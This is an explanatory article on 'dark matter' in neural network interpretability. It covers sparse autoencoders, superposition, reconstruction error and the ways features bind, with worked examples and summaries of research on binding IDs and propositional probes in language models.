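# Dark matter in neural network interpretability

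## What does interpretability search for, and what is meant by dark matter?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can check. Researchers can inspect a network's weights, but nobody can read a meaning off billions of numbers, so they look for larger units. The usual candidates are directions in the space of the network's internal states. One direction might represent the feature "this text is in French", and another "this text mentions a dog". Since 2024, researchers have called what this search misses "dark matter". The term covers features too rare for the search to find, the share of the internal state that the known directions do not account for, and information about how features relate to each other. A method that addresses one of these problems may not help with the other two.

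### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers communicate through the residual stream, which holds one vector per token that every layer reads from and adds to. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) traced this communication in two language models and found that the models write features into small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them.

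The simplest thing to interpret would be a single neuron, meaning one entry of the activation. That often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A direction is more general than a neuron. It is a unit vector that may draw on every entry of the activation at once. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are weighted sums of such directions:

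x = Σ aᵢvᵢ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is an activation with n entries, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the coefficient aᵢ is that feature's strength on a given token. Most coefficients are zero on any one token. Chris Olah of Anthropic noted in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that earlier statements of the hypothesis had conflated the claim that each feature has a single direction with the claim that features combine by adding and scaling. He thinks the second claim matters more.

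Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) think of it as a unit of data that is useful for later computation, which may concern the input ("apple"), an intermediate step, or the output ("open mouth"). Calling features missing assumes that they are properties the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found them. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they lean towards the former because similar features appear in different models.

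The formula allows the number of features m to exceed the number of dimensions n. When it does, the network holds its features in superposition, along directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data and showed how this can arise. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together. When the features were sparse, the network stored more than two, but they interfered with each other, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

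### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers commonly look for a feature's direction in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small and usually linear model, on labelled examples to read one property from the activations. The researcher has to name that property in advance. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

A linear probe can do badly on a feature even when the network represents it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are active, so for small p it recovers almost all the variance of each feature (99% at p = 0.01). The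 best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each, however small p is.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much simpler network whose only job is to rebuild activations from a few parts. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the following loss small on average:

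L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation x into a longer vector z, using ReLU to replace negative entries with zero. The entries of z are the latents. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own unit vector, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. These columns form the dictionary, and each is a candidate for the direction of one feature. In the loss, the squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and the λ term penalizes the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero.

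Without that pressure towards zero, the problem would have no unique answer, because z is longer than x. Stronger algorithms exist for the same task, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, partly because it scales to very large datasets. They trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot extract from the activations.

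A latent may match one feature of the network, a blend of several, or none.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has only two numbers per activation and has to store three features: duck, capybara and pond. The best it can do is to spread the directions evenly, 120° apart:

v_duck = (1, 0), v_capybara = (−0.5, 0.87), v_pond = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two is −0.5, where perpendicular directions would give 0. Some overlap is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues explain that for m unit vectors in n dimensions, the sum of the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors must be at least m(m − n)/n. For three vectors in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, which is exactly the sum for this arrangement.

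If only the duck is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct output of 1 for the duck and 0 for the other two. If every input contains just one of the three, all the activations lie on three rays from the origin, and an SAE with three latents can assign one latent to each ray. When this works, the SAE recovers three directions in a space that has room for only two perpendicular ones. The SAE does not label the directions, so someone still has to look at the inputs that activate each latent and decide which one means "duck".

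Trouble starts when features occur together. In general the readout along direction i is

⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩

where the first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Put in a duck at strength 1 and a capybara at strength 0.4. The duck reads 0.8, a little low. The capybara reads 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the capybara has vanished from the readout although it is in the activation.

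A better decoder could recover it. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0 give the same point as 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. Of the solutions with no negative strengths, the true one here has the smallest sum. But if duck, capybara and pond are all present at equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an empty scene, and no decoder can tell the two scenes apart. Real layers have far more dimensions, much smaller overlaps between any two directions, and far more features.

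### What researchers have called dark matter

Olah used the term in July 2024, in an informal note that Anthropic asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features. Some represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops, which suggested to Olah that a great many rarer features remained. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. He suggested that most features might be so rare that dictionary learning would never find them. He was using the term in its older astronomical sense, for matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence is visible. Here, the visible influence is the model's correct answers. Olah said that whether such features are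 really out of reach depends on whether someone finds a far more efficient method.

Three months later, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* to mean something measurable, the variance in activations that an SAE fails to explain. They studied the reconstruction error vector for each token, x − x̂, and found, among other things, that much of it is predictable from the activation. The usual summary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. Unlike Olah's quantity, FVU can be calculated without guessing what the network has learned.

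It is tempting to treat the FVU as a count of missing features. The duck, capybara and pond show why that fails. Let each input contain exactly one of them at strength 1, with the pond on one input in 10,000 and the other two equally common. A dictionary with latents for the duck and the capybara alone can rebuild every other input perfectly. It lacks a third of the features, and its FVU is about 0.013%. Now make all three equally common and give the SAE the right three directions, with λ = 0.2. The penalty makes it worthwhile to report each latent slightly too small, at 0.9 instead of 1, since (1 − z)² + 0.2z is smallest there. No feature is missing, and the FVU is 1%, some 75 times higher. (The SAEs that Engels and colleagues examined do not have this particular fault. One design keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero; the other penalises the number of active latents and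 ignores their size.)

The FVU can mislead even as a measure of variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside one dominant direction. Shi and colleagues found that "dark matter" has also been used for the share of a model's computation, traced as weighted paths from input to output, that runs through reconstruction errors, and for the proportion of prompts for which researchers felt they had a satisfying explanation. They warn against comparing these numbers with each other or with the FVU, and we see no way to convert one into another.

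### The duck on the capybara

Wattenberg and Viégas, also writing in July 2024, had a different worry. Suppose a network has a direction for "duck" and a direction for "capybara", and suppose an SAE has found both. A picture of a duck perched on a capybara gives

x = v_duck + v_capybara

and a picture of a capybara perched on a duck gives v_capybara + v_duck, which is the same vector. Addition has no order. An interpreter with a complete list of the active features would write down "duck, capybara" for either picture and would have made no mistake about either animal. The list still leaves out which one is on top. Adding a feature for "perched on" does not help, because both pictures contain perching.

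If the activation were only this sum, the network could not tell the pictures apart either, and nothing would be hidden. If the network does distinguish them, it must store the relation in some form that the sum leaves out, and a search for one meaningful direction per concept may miss it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this possibility "dark matter" and class it as a false negative, meaning that something is present but the search does not find it. The search may miss the relation itself, or a feature that exists only as a particular combination and occurs too rarely for the dictionary to learn. The second case overlaps with Olah's rare features, but the cause is different because each part of the combination may be common.

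Wattenberg and Viégas contrast dark matter with a false positive they call feature multiplicity. A network might use one direction for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath, so an SAE would find two latents for the same concept. They call such duplicates echo features. Someone counting latents would then overestimate how many concepts the network has, whereas dark matter leads to an underestimate, and both errors can occur in the same dictionary.

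The two errors are also connected, so merging latents that look like duplicates can discard information. If a dictionary has separate latents for "duck on top" and "duck underneath", those latents together capture the relation. Labeling both "duck" and merging them would remove it from the dictionary.

All of this is conjecture about what networks might do, as Wattenberg and Viégas say. One check that doesn't depend on any dictionary is to ask the model which animal is on top. If it answers reliably while the same latents are active for both scenes, the relation is represented somewhere those latents don't cover, either in that activation or in the activations of other tokens.

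## How can combining features hide them from a search for directions?

A network that can tell a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck has to represent which animal is on top. Representing which item goes with which is called binding. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, some decades before transformers existed, and Wattenberg and Viégas collected the ones most relevant to interpretability.

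An SAE can learn a direction only if the direction recurs, with a stable meaning, in enough of the training activations. A linear probe is trained on labels, so the direction need not be common, but the property has to be close to a linear function of the probe's input activation. Some forms of binding meet both conditions, so they hide almost nothing, though they fill the SAE's dictionary with near-duplicates. Other forms of binding fail one or both conditions.

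### Adding transformed copies

The simplest repair to plain addition is to transform the two vectors differently before adding them. Let x describe the animal on top and y the animal underneath, choose two different n × n matrices A and B, and store

r = Ax + By

The duck on the capybara becomes Av_duck + Bv_capybara, and the capybara on the duck becomes Av_capybara + Bv_duck. These vectors differ for almost any choice of A and B.

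Suppose that A and B are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so Av_duck is nearly perpendicular to Bv_duck and to all the other transformed directions. Writing x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bᵢvᵢ gives

r = Σ aᵢ(Avᵢ) + Σ bᵢ(Bvᵢ)

This is still a weighted sum of fixed directions, but there are now 2m of them instead of m. If x and y are sparse, then r is sparse too. Wattenberg and Viégas conclude that a capable dictionary learning algorithm, given enough samples, is likely to find all 2m. A linear probe also works, because the inner product ⟨r, Av_duck⟩ gives the strength of "duck on top", plus some interference from the other active features.

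The dictionary therefore contains the relation in the form of echo features. Anyone who knew A and B could pair these features up, because the matrix BA⁻¹ maps every "on top" direction to its "underneath" partner. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up a large number of redundant latents, which would be strong evidence that a real network works this way. The number of pairs must be greater than n, because any n linearly independent directions can be mapped to any n targets by a single matrix.

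Larger structures need more copies. A list of k items needs k matrices and produces km directions. A tree can use the rule r_parent = M₁c₁ + M₂c₂ at every branch point, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of the two children. Because M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ are generally different, each position in the tree gets its own transformation. A binary tree with eight leaves has 8m directions for its leaves alone, which all interfere slightly with each other.

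Each copy is also rarer than the original concept. If "duck" occurs in one activation in 1,000, spread evenly over eight positions, each of its eight directions occurs in one activation in 8,000. An SAE might then fail to learn a concept that was barely common enough to learn before. Additive binding can hide features this way, but the effect is mild because the frequency falls only in proportion to the number of positions.

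### When the best predictor is a poor control

Duplicates can mislead people who want to change what a network does. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a transformer layer whose only function is to add to each token's residual stream a transformed copy of the previous token:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let v_tox be the direction for toxic content before this layer. After the layer, a toxic current word shows up along v_tox and a toxic previous word along Av_tox. A researcher who trains a probe on tokens throughout the text might end up with ⟨t′, v_tox + Av_tox⟩. Another researcher might train only on the last token of each prompt, in a dataset where that token is always a harmless function word. Only the previous word can be toxic in those examples, so this probe might end up as ⟨t′, Av_tox⟩. Both probes may predict toxicity well.

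The second researcher tries to make the network less toxic by subtracting Av_tox. Suppose, with invented weights, that later layers compute the toxicity of the next word as 0.9⟨t′, v_tox⟩ + 0.1⟨t′, Av_tox⟩. On a token where both directions are present at strength 1, the subtraction lowers the probe's reading from 1 to 0 but lowers the next word's toxicity only from 1 to 0.9. Subtracting v_tox instead would have lowered the toxicity to 0.1 and left the probe's reading at 1. The best intervention probably removes some of each direction in unequal amounts, and finding those amounts requires experiments on the network.

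Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy. They cite four reports of real systems in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it. These reports are consistent with the echo explanation but don't establish it, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, and so the same gap could appear in a network with no echo features. Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge this and present the toxicity example as a plausibility argument.

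### Multiplying features

Additive binding breaks down when one activation has to hold several pairs. Put a duck on a capybara and, in the same scene, a frog on a heron. The sum is

A(v_duck + v_frog) + B(v_capybara + v_heron)

which is also the sum for a duck on a heron and a frog on a capybara. The activation records which animals are on top and which are underneath, but not who is sitting on whom. To keep the pairs apart, a network can multiply the two vectors together.

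In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed the standard way of doing this, which is to take the outer product xyᵀ of the two vectors. This is an n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of x times the j-th entry of y. If duck = (1, 0) and capybara = (0, 1), the table for a duck on a capybara has a single 1 in its top right corner, and the table for a capybara on a duck has a single 1 in its bottom left corner. Anyone who knows y can recover x, up to a scale factor, by multiplying the table by y: (xyᵀ)y = ‖y‖²x.

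The table has n² entries and an activation has only n. Much of the work on vector symbolic architectures, a family of schemes for storing symbolic structures in vectors, consists of ways around this mismatch. The usual one is to compress the table to n numbers with a linear projection π, at the price of making recovery approximate. Expanding x and y as before gives

r = π(xyᵀ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

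There are now m² potential directions, one for each ordered pair of features, and no separate direction for "duck". The linear representation hypothesis still formally holds, with pairs as the features, so the difficulty is practical.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each present in x with probability 1/1,000 and in y with the same probability, all independently. There are 100 million ordered pairs, and each occurs about once in a million activations. Since x and y each contain ten active features on average, about 100 of these rare pairs are active at once.

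Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, in which a one-in-a-million pair would appear about 8,000 times. That might be enough data, but their largest dictionary has room for only 0.13% of the pairs. If the individual features were a hundred times rarer, at 1/100,000, a given pair would appear an average of 0.8 times in the whole dataset, and a larger dictionary would not help. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring" and "architecture", which may each be common enough to find even if "inspiring architecture" is not.

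Real features are not independent, so some pairs are far more common than this calculation allows, and an SAE would presumably learn those first. The dictionary of Bricken and colleagues does contain one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions in general. The survey compares this to the proliferation that outer products would cause, though it also notes that Bricken and colleagues connect the pattern to the uneven distribution of features.

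A linear probe does better than an SAE on a particular pair. Given labelled pictures of ducks on capybaras, it can look for π(v_duck v_capybaraᵀ), however few latents the SAE has. Probing for "duck on top of anything" is harder, because the duck's contribution to the activation, π(v_duck yᵀ), changes with every partner y. Any linear readout of that contribution equals ⟨u, y⟩ for some fixed vector u, so the probe needs a u that gives a clearly positive number for every possible partner. Such a u exists if the partners are linearly independent, but almost certainly doesn't if they point in random directions and there are many times more partners than dimensions. In that case, binding hides a common feature from a linear probe, even though anyone who knew the partner could recover it.

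All of this assumes that both sides of the product vary freely. If y instead comes from a short fixed list of roles, such as "top" and "underneath", then for each fixed y, π(xyᵀ) is a linear function of x, A_y x for some matrix A_y. Adding up the two roles gives A_top x₁ + A_underneath x₂, which is additive binding again. An outer product with k roles therefore produces km directions rather than m².

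### Exclusive or

Another family of vector symbolic architectures uses vectors of zeros and ones. The operation ⊕, exclusive or (XOR), compares two such vectors entry by entry and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. To bind x and y, fix a permutation P that rearranges the entries of a vector, and store

r = x ⊕ P(y)

The permutation makes the order of x and y matter. Let P move the last entry to the front, and take x = 110 and y = 011. Then P(y) = 101 and r = x ⊕ P(y) = 110 ⊕ 101 = 011. Combining r with P(y) again gives 011 ⊕ 101 = 110, which is x.

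Suppose that every entry of x and y is an independent fair coin flip, and fix any x. As y runs through its 2ⁿ equally likely values, P(y) takes each possible value exactly once, and so does r. Hence

Pr(r | x) = 2⁻ⁿ = Pr(r)

for every x and every r. The vector r is statistically independent of x, and by the same reasoning it is independent of y. No probe of any kind can beat guessing if it reads only r. An SAE trained on r would be looking for structure in coin flips. Yet x = r ⊕ P(y) is exact once y is known.

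If the network keeps y elsewhere in the same activation, a nonlinear probe with access to the whole activation could learn to combine y with r, but a linear probe still could not. For a single entry, r and P(y) have four equally likely combinations, and x is 1 in the two where they differ. No straight line separates those two from the others, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right, or 75%.

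This concealment depends on the coins being fair, but the features that SAEs look for are absent most of the time. If each entry of x and y is instead 1 with probability 1%, an entry of x is 1 only about once in 10,000 cases when the matching entry of r is 0, and half the time when it is 1. With features this sparse, XOR is almost the same as addition, and r provides considerable information about x. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that traditional binary schemes use very long, dense vectors. A network that stored its features in a dense binary code would violate the sparsity that an SAE relies on even before any binding took place.

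### Labels with no meaning of their own

Databases link two records by giving them the same identifier. A transformer could do the same with tokens. On reading "the duck is red and the capybara is blue", it might add a vector g₁ to the activations for "duck" and "red", and a different vector g₂ to those for "capybara" and "blue". A later layer that needs the duck's colour can look for the colour token with the matching label. In the survey's notation, the network treats two tokens as bound when

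A_id tᵢ ≈ A_id tⱼ

where A_id is a low-rank matrix that picks out the part of the activation that holds the ID vector. Nothing requires g₁ to mean "red" or "duck". It only has to be far from the other labels in the same text, and in the next text the network may use quite different ones.

If the labels are arbitrary in each context, a dictionary has no consistent directions to learn. Suppose the network picks each ID vector at random, with no preferred direction in the subspace that A_id reads. For any fixed direction d in that subspace, the inner product ⟨g, d⟩ then has the same distribution over texts in which the duck is red as over texts in which it is blue. A probe that reads only the duck's token therefore can't use the ID vector to predict the duck's colour. An SAE can leave this part of the activation in its reconstruction error, or it can use latents to cover the subspace, but those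 latents would respond to unrelated texts whose labels happened to be similar.

This is another case of XOR. If a label were a single random bit, "these two tokens belong together" would be true exactly when gᵢ ⊕ gⱼ = 0. Either bit alone gives no information about whether the tokens belong together, but the two bits together determine it. A linear probe given both tokens still fails, because whether two vectors match is not a weighted sum of their entries. A researcher with labelled pairs of tokens could instead fit A_id directly, by looking for a projection that brings bound tokens close together. Rarity does not cause the problem, and neither a larger dictionary nor more data would solve it.

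How much an ID mechanism would hide depends on how arbitrary the labels are, which experiments like those Feng and Steinhardt began in 2023 could test. If a model always gave the first object in a text the same label, the label's direction would recur, and an SAE could learn a latent for "belongs to the first object".

Pointers are a related case, in which the network stores the position of the other token, as in r = tᵢ + A_r pⱼ, where pⱼ is the vector for position j. Positions do recur across texts, so a dictionary could contain a latent for "refers to token 7". An interpreter would still have to look up token 7 to learn what that latent means in a particular text.

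A relation can also lie in the difference between two activations. In the language model BERT, researchers found a matrix M for which ‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² is close to the number of steps between two words in the sentence's parse tree, where tᵢ and tⱼ are the words' activations. An SAE that reconstructs one token's activation at a time doesn't receive that difference as input, and Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on differences between tokens as well.

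### Do trained transformers bind features in these ways?

Wattenberg and Viégas offered all this as conjecture, and the evidence they could cite in 2024 on vector symbolic architectures was mixed. Lewis and colleagues had looked for these architectures in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with largely negative results. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky had found signs of tensor structure in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Additive binding seemed a more natural fit for transformers, because an attention head takes one token's activation, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to another token's residual stream. But the fit is loose, since transformers contain nonlinear steps, a single head's matrix has low rank, and the matrices of different heads are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal.

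Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, interprets attention as a soft form of binding and unbinding. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and its output at token i is a weighted average of the values, with most weight on the tokens whose keys best match token i's query. In this interpretation, a key is a role, a value is the filler of that role, and a query is used to retrieve the filler of a given role. The retrieved fillers are then added to the residual stream. Dhayalkar says that the analogy is closest when keys are nearly orthogonal and each head attends to few tokens, and that real heads often depart from both conditions. The argument is conceptual and does not settle how often trained models meet them. It also supports the existence of hidden features less than the term "binding" might suggest, because when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token,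 it adds a fixed matrix times that token's activation, which is just another term in a sum.

Stronger evidence comes from fitting an explicit formula to the activations of trained models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used

x ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where each fᵢ is a vector for a filler such as "poet", each rᵢ is a vector for a role such as "subject", ⊗ is the outer product, and W and b turn the resulting table into a vector the size of an activation. The researchers specify the fillers and roles, and training finds the vectors, W and b. They then put the formula's output in place of the real activation and check whether whatever reads it still produces the right answer.

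In seven language models, they applied this to the activation at the full stop after a sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet". A decoder trained on the real activations recovered the whole sentence from the formula's output every time. In a more demanding test, they replaced GPT-OSS-20b's own activations for the input with the formula's output. The model's behaviour stayed largely the same on tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar.

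With a short list of roles, the formula reduces to additive binding with one matrix per role, although its outer product might suggest m² directions. McCoy and colleagues also tried a version in which both sides of the product vary freely. For lists of nouns, they made each word's role the word before it, so every ordered pair of nouns had its own term. That version used 301 roles and did substantially worse than one with 12 roles based on position in the list. At least for short lists, position describes these models better than free pairing of words.

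They also fitted the formula to sentences that left out a particular combination of word and role, such as "scientist" as the subject, and it still worked on sentences that included that combination. If the network had an unrelated direction for every combination, the training sentences could not have provided the information needed for the missing one. The echoes appear to be systematic copies, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds probes around that kind of structure.

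In a companion experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the formula to sentences built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs, then used it to write an SAE's weights directly, with one latent for each combination of word and role. That takes 159 latents (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs), although the template allows 29,645 different sentences. Across three language models and three embedding models, these SAEs accounted for 96% of the variance on average. In 95% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the model, their latents responded more strongly when the word was present in the right role than when it was not. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" are separate latents, as the analysis of additive binding predicts.

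SAEs that Zhang and McCoy trained in the usual way, without labels, matched the same concepts less well, at 73% to 98%. Usable latents have been shown to exist in these activations, so any shortfall comes from how the SAE learns rather than from the form of binding.

These experiments are narrow in scope because the sentences follow templates and the researchers choose the roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues say they are not claiming that networks compute tensor products, only that the resulting activations have that structure. Given only the words and their roles, Zhang and McCoy's formula explained more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models, but for the language models they report only that it explained more than 60%. Even when the formula fits well, the variance it leaves unexplained could contain other relational information.

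### What linear XORs do and don't show

One result at first seemed to support binary binding. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) had set out to refute the idea that language models linearly represent the XOR of any two features that they represent linearly. The test used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on Llama-2-13B could detect whether the speaker was Alice and whether the sentence contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of the two (true when exactly one of them holds) almost perfectly, though the model has no obvious use for it.

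The result did not hold everywhere. One commenter, using Amazon reviews and a different model, read the two basic features with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%. A probe for plain "or" scores 75% on a balanced XOR task, because "or" and XOR disagree only when both features are present. When Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B, the XOR probe no longer beat this 75% baseline, which suggests that the effect depends on something the model learned.

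Another commenter proposed that the model does not compute the XOR as such, and that each feature just comes out slightly differently when the other is present. A little algebra shows why that would be enough. Let a and b be 1 when the two features are present and 0 otherwise, and write the average activation as

μ + aα + bβ + abγ

The vector γ is zero only if the network processes the two features without interaction. If γ lies outside the plane spanned by α and β, a linear probe can read the product ab. Since a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab, it can also read the XOR, as long as γ is large enough to stand out from the noise.

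Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found something similar in a toy network with 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. Training the network to compute "and" for all 4,950 pairs of inputs produced a layer in which every neuron contributed to every output. A linear readout from that layer can approximate any logical function of two inputs, including XOR. Newgas got much the same result with the first layer frozen at random values. That is somewhat at odds with the shuffled Llama result, though the toy network receives far cleaner inputs than a layer deep inside a language model.

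Marks pointed out that when b is always absent from the training data, a and a ⊕ b have the same value, so a probe trained to detect a could learn either one. If it learns a ⊕ b, it will give the wrong answer whenever b is present. In practice, probes often still work after such shifts in the data. Newgas suggests this is because reading the XOR in the toy network takes considerably larger weights than reading a basic feature (about 2.4 times larger, going by the published coefficients), and standard training penalizes large weights.

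In Llama-2-13B, the basic features stayed readable alongside their XOR. This differs from binary binding, where r replaces x and y, and the information is hidden because only the combination remains. If models do carry many combinations like this XOR as by-products, interpreters will find too many readable directions, some of which the network may never use.

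## What relational information has been found inside language models?

A probe can find a direction that a model never uses, so most researchers who study binding in trained models also intervene on the activations. They run the model on two texts, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. If copying one token's activation changes the model's answer about where Alice is, that activation carries information the model uses.

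### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. A model can learn from training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can learn where Bob lives only from the text, so the link between Bob and Thailand has to be somewhere in its activations.

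Their hypothesis was that the model links each pair with ID vectors, which they call binding IDs. Write Z for a token's activations at all layers taken together. Then

Z_Alice = f(Alice) + b(0), Z_France = g(France) + c(0)

Z_Bob = f(Bob) + b(1), Z_Thailand = g(Thailand) + c(1)

The vector f describes the person, g describes the country, and b and c are the IDs. The vectors b(1) and c(1) need not be equal, as long as later layers can match them.

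In the first test, the researchers replaced France's activations with those of the first country in a different text. They froze every other token's activations so that the change could not spread. If the hypothesis is right, the new country's activations carry ID 0, so the model should place Alice there. The model, LLaMA-30b, did so, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. When the researchers replaced Alice's activations too, the model paired the new name with the new country. Questions about Alice then produced roughly equal probabilities for all the countries.

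A simpler mechanism, in which the model pairs each name with the nearest country, would also fit these results. The LLaMA models represent a token's position by a rotation inside the attention computation, so Feng and Steinhardt could make an activation appear elsewhere in the text without changing its contents. They moved the two names until each was in the other's position. If location alone determined the pairs, the answers should have swapped too, but their probabilities hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured countries in later positions regardless of who lived there.

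The third test checked whether IDs combine with the rest of the activation by addition. If so, subtracting the first country's activations from the second's and averaging over many texts should cancel out the content specific to each country and leave the difference between their IDs, c(1) − c(0). The researchers estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should make the model swap the two countries' residents. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' IDs in the same way reduced it to at most 1%. The two swaps should cancel out when made together, and accuracy did return to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

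The success of the averaging matters for dark matter because it shows that the model reuses the same IDs across texts. If the model had chosen arbitrary labels for each text, the differences would have pointed in unrelated directions and averaged out to roughly zero. The IDs even carry over between tasks. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with substitutes estimated from the original task or from other tasks. IDs from the original task gave 88% accuracy, those from a text that lists all the names before any countries gave 87%, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. IDs from biographies, where the attributes are several tokens long, gave only 47%. Random substitutes gave 31%, about chance.

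An SAE could therefore learn latents for these IDs, but a complete list of directions would give only "Bob, second person" at one token and "Thailand, second country" at another. To find out that Bob lives in Thailand, someone would have to compare the two tokens and know that these two latents match. This is a milder problem than the one Wattenberg and Viégas feared, because the dictionary may contain the latents needed to infer the relation, even though it doesn't contain the relation itself.

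However, the IDs form a continuous space rather than a fixed set of tags. In LLaMA-13b, weighted combinations of known IDs also worked as IDs, even when some weights were negative. The model confused two pairs when their IDs were close together but reliably distinguished them when the IDs were far apart. A dictionary might divide this space among latents with arbitrary boundaries.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. However, they found that on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

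### Reading out who has which property

If matching IDs tie a name to a country, a researcher can read the relation by measuring the match, without asking the model a question. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a method for this and tests it on Tulu-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each input text describes two people, with a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each.

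The first step uses ordinary linear probes, which detect the names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. The second step has to decide which country belongs to which name. Feng and colleagues assume that there is a matrix H for which

b(k)ᵀ H c(k′)

is large only when k = k′. One could fit H to labelled examples of bound tokens, but it would then capture only the kinds of ID that occur in those examples. They estimated it from the model's own behaviour instead.

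To do this, they take a text with two pairs and move the two names' IDs to their midpoint, then do the same for the countries. The model can now only guess who lives where. Next they add a vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second, and add a vector y to the first country and subtract it from the second. Let F(x, y) be the average probability that the model then gives to the correct country. With no change, F(0, 0) = 0.5. If x and y work as a matching pair of IDs, F rises. The matrix of second derivatives

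Hᵢⱼ = ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ at x = y = 0

records how much a small change to entry i of the names and a small change to entry j of the countries help when they occur together. This tests possible IDs in every direction, including directions that the original texts never used. Feng and colleagues turn H into a similarity score between tokens, and assign each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest score.

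The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. They scored the probes with the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the decoded set and the true set divided by the number in either. This index penalizes binding mistakes heavily. If a text states six facts and the probes recover every word but swap the two countries, four propositions are right, two are wrong and two are missing, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5. The probes came within 10% of the score obtained by prompting the model.

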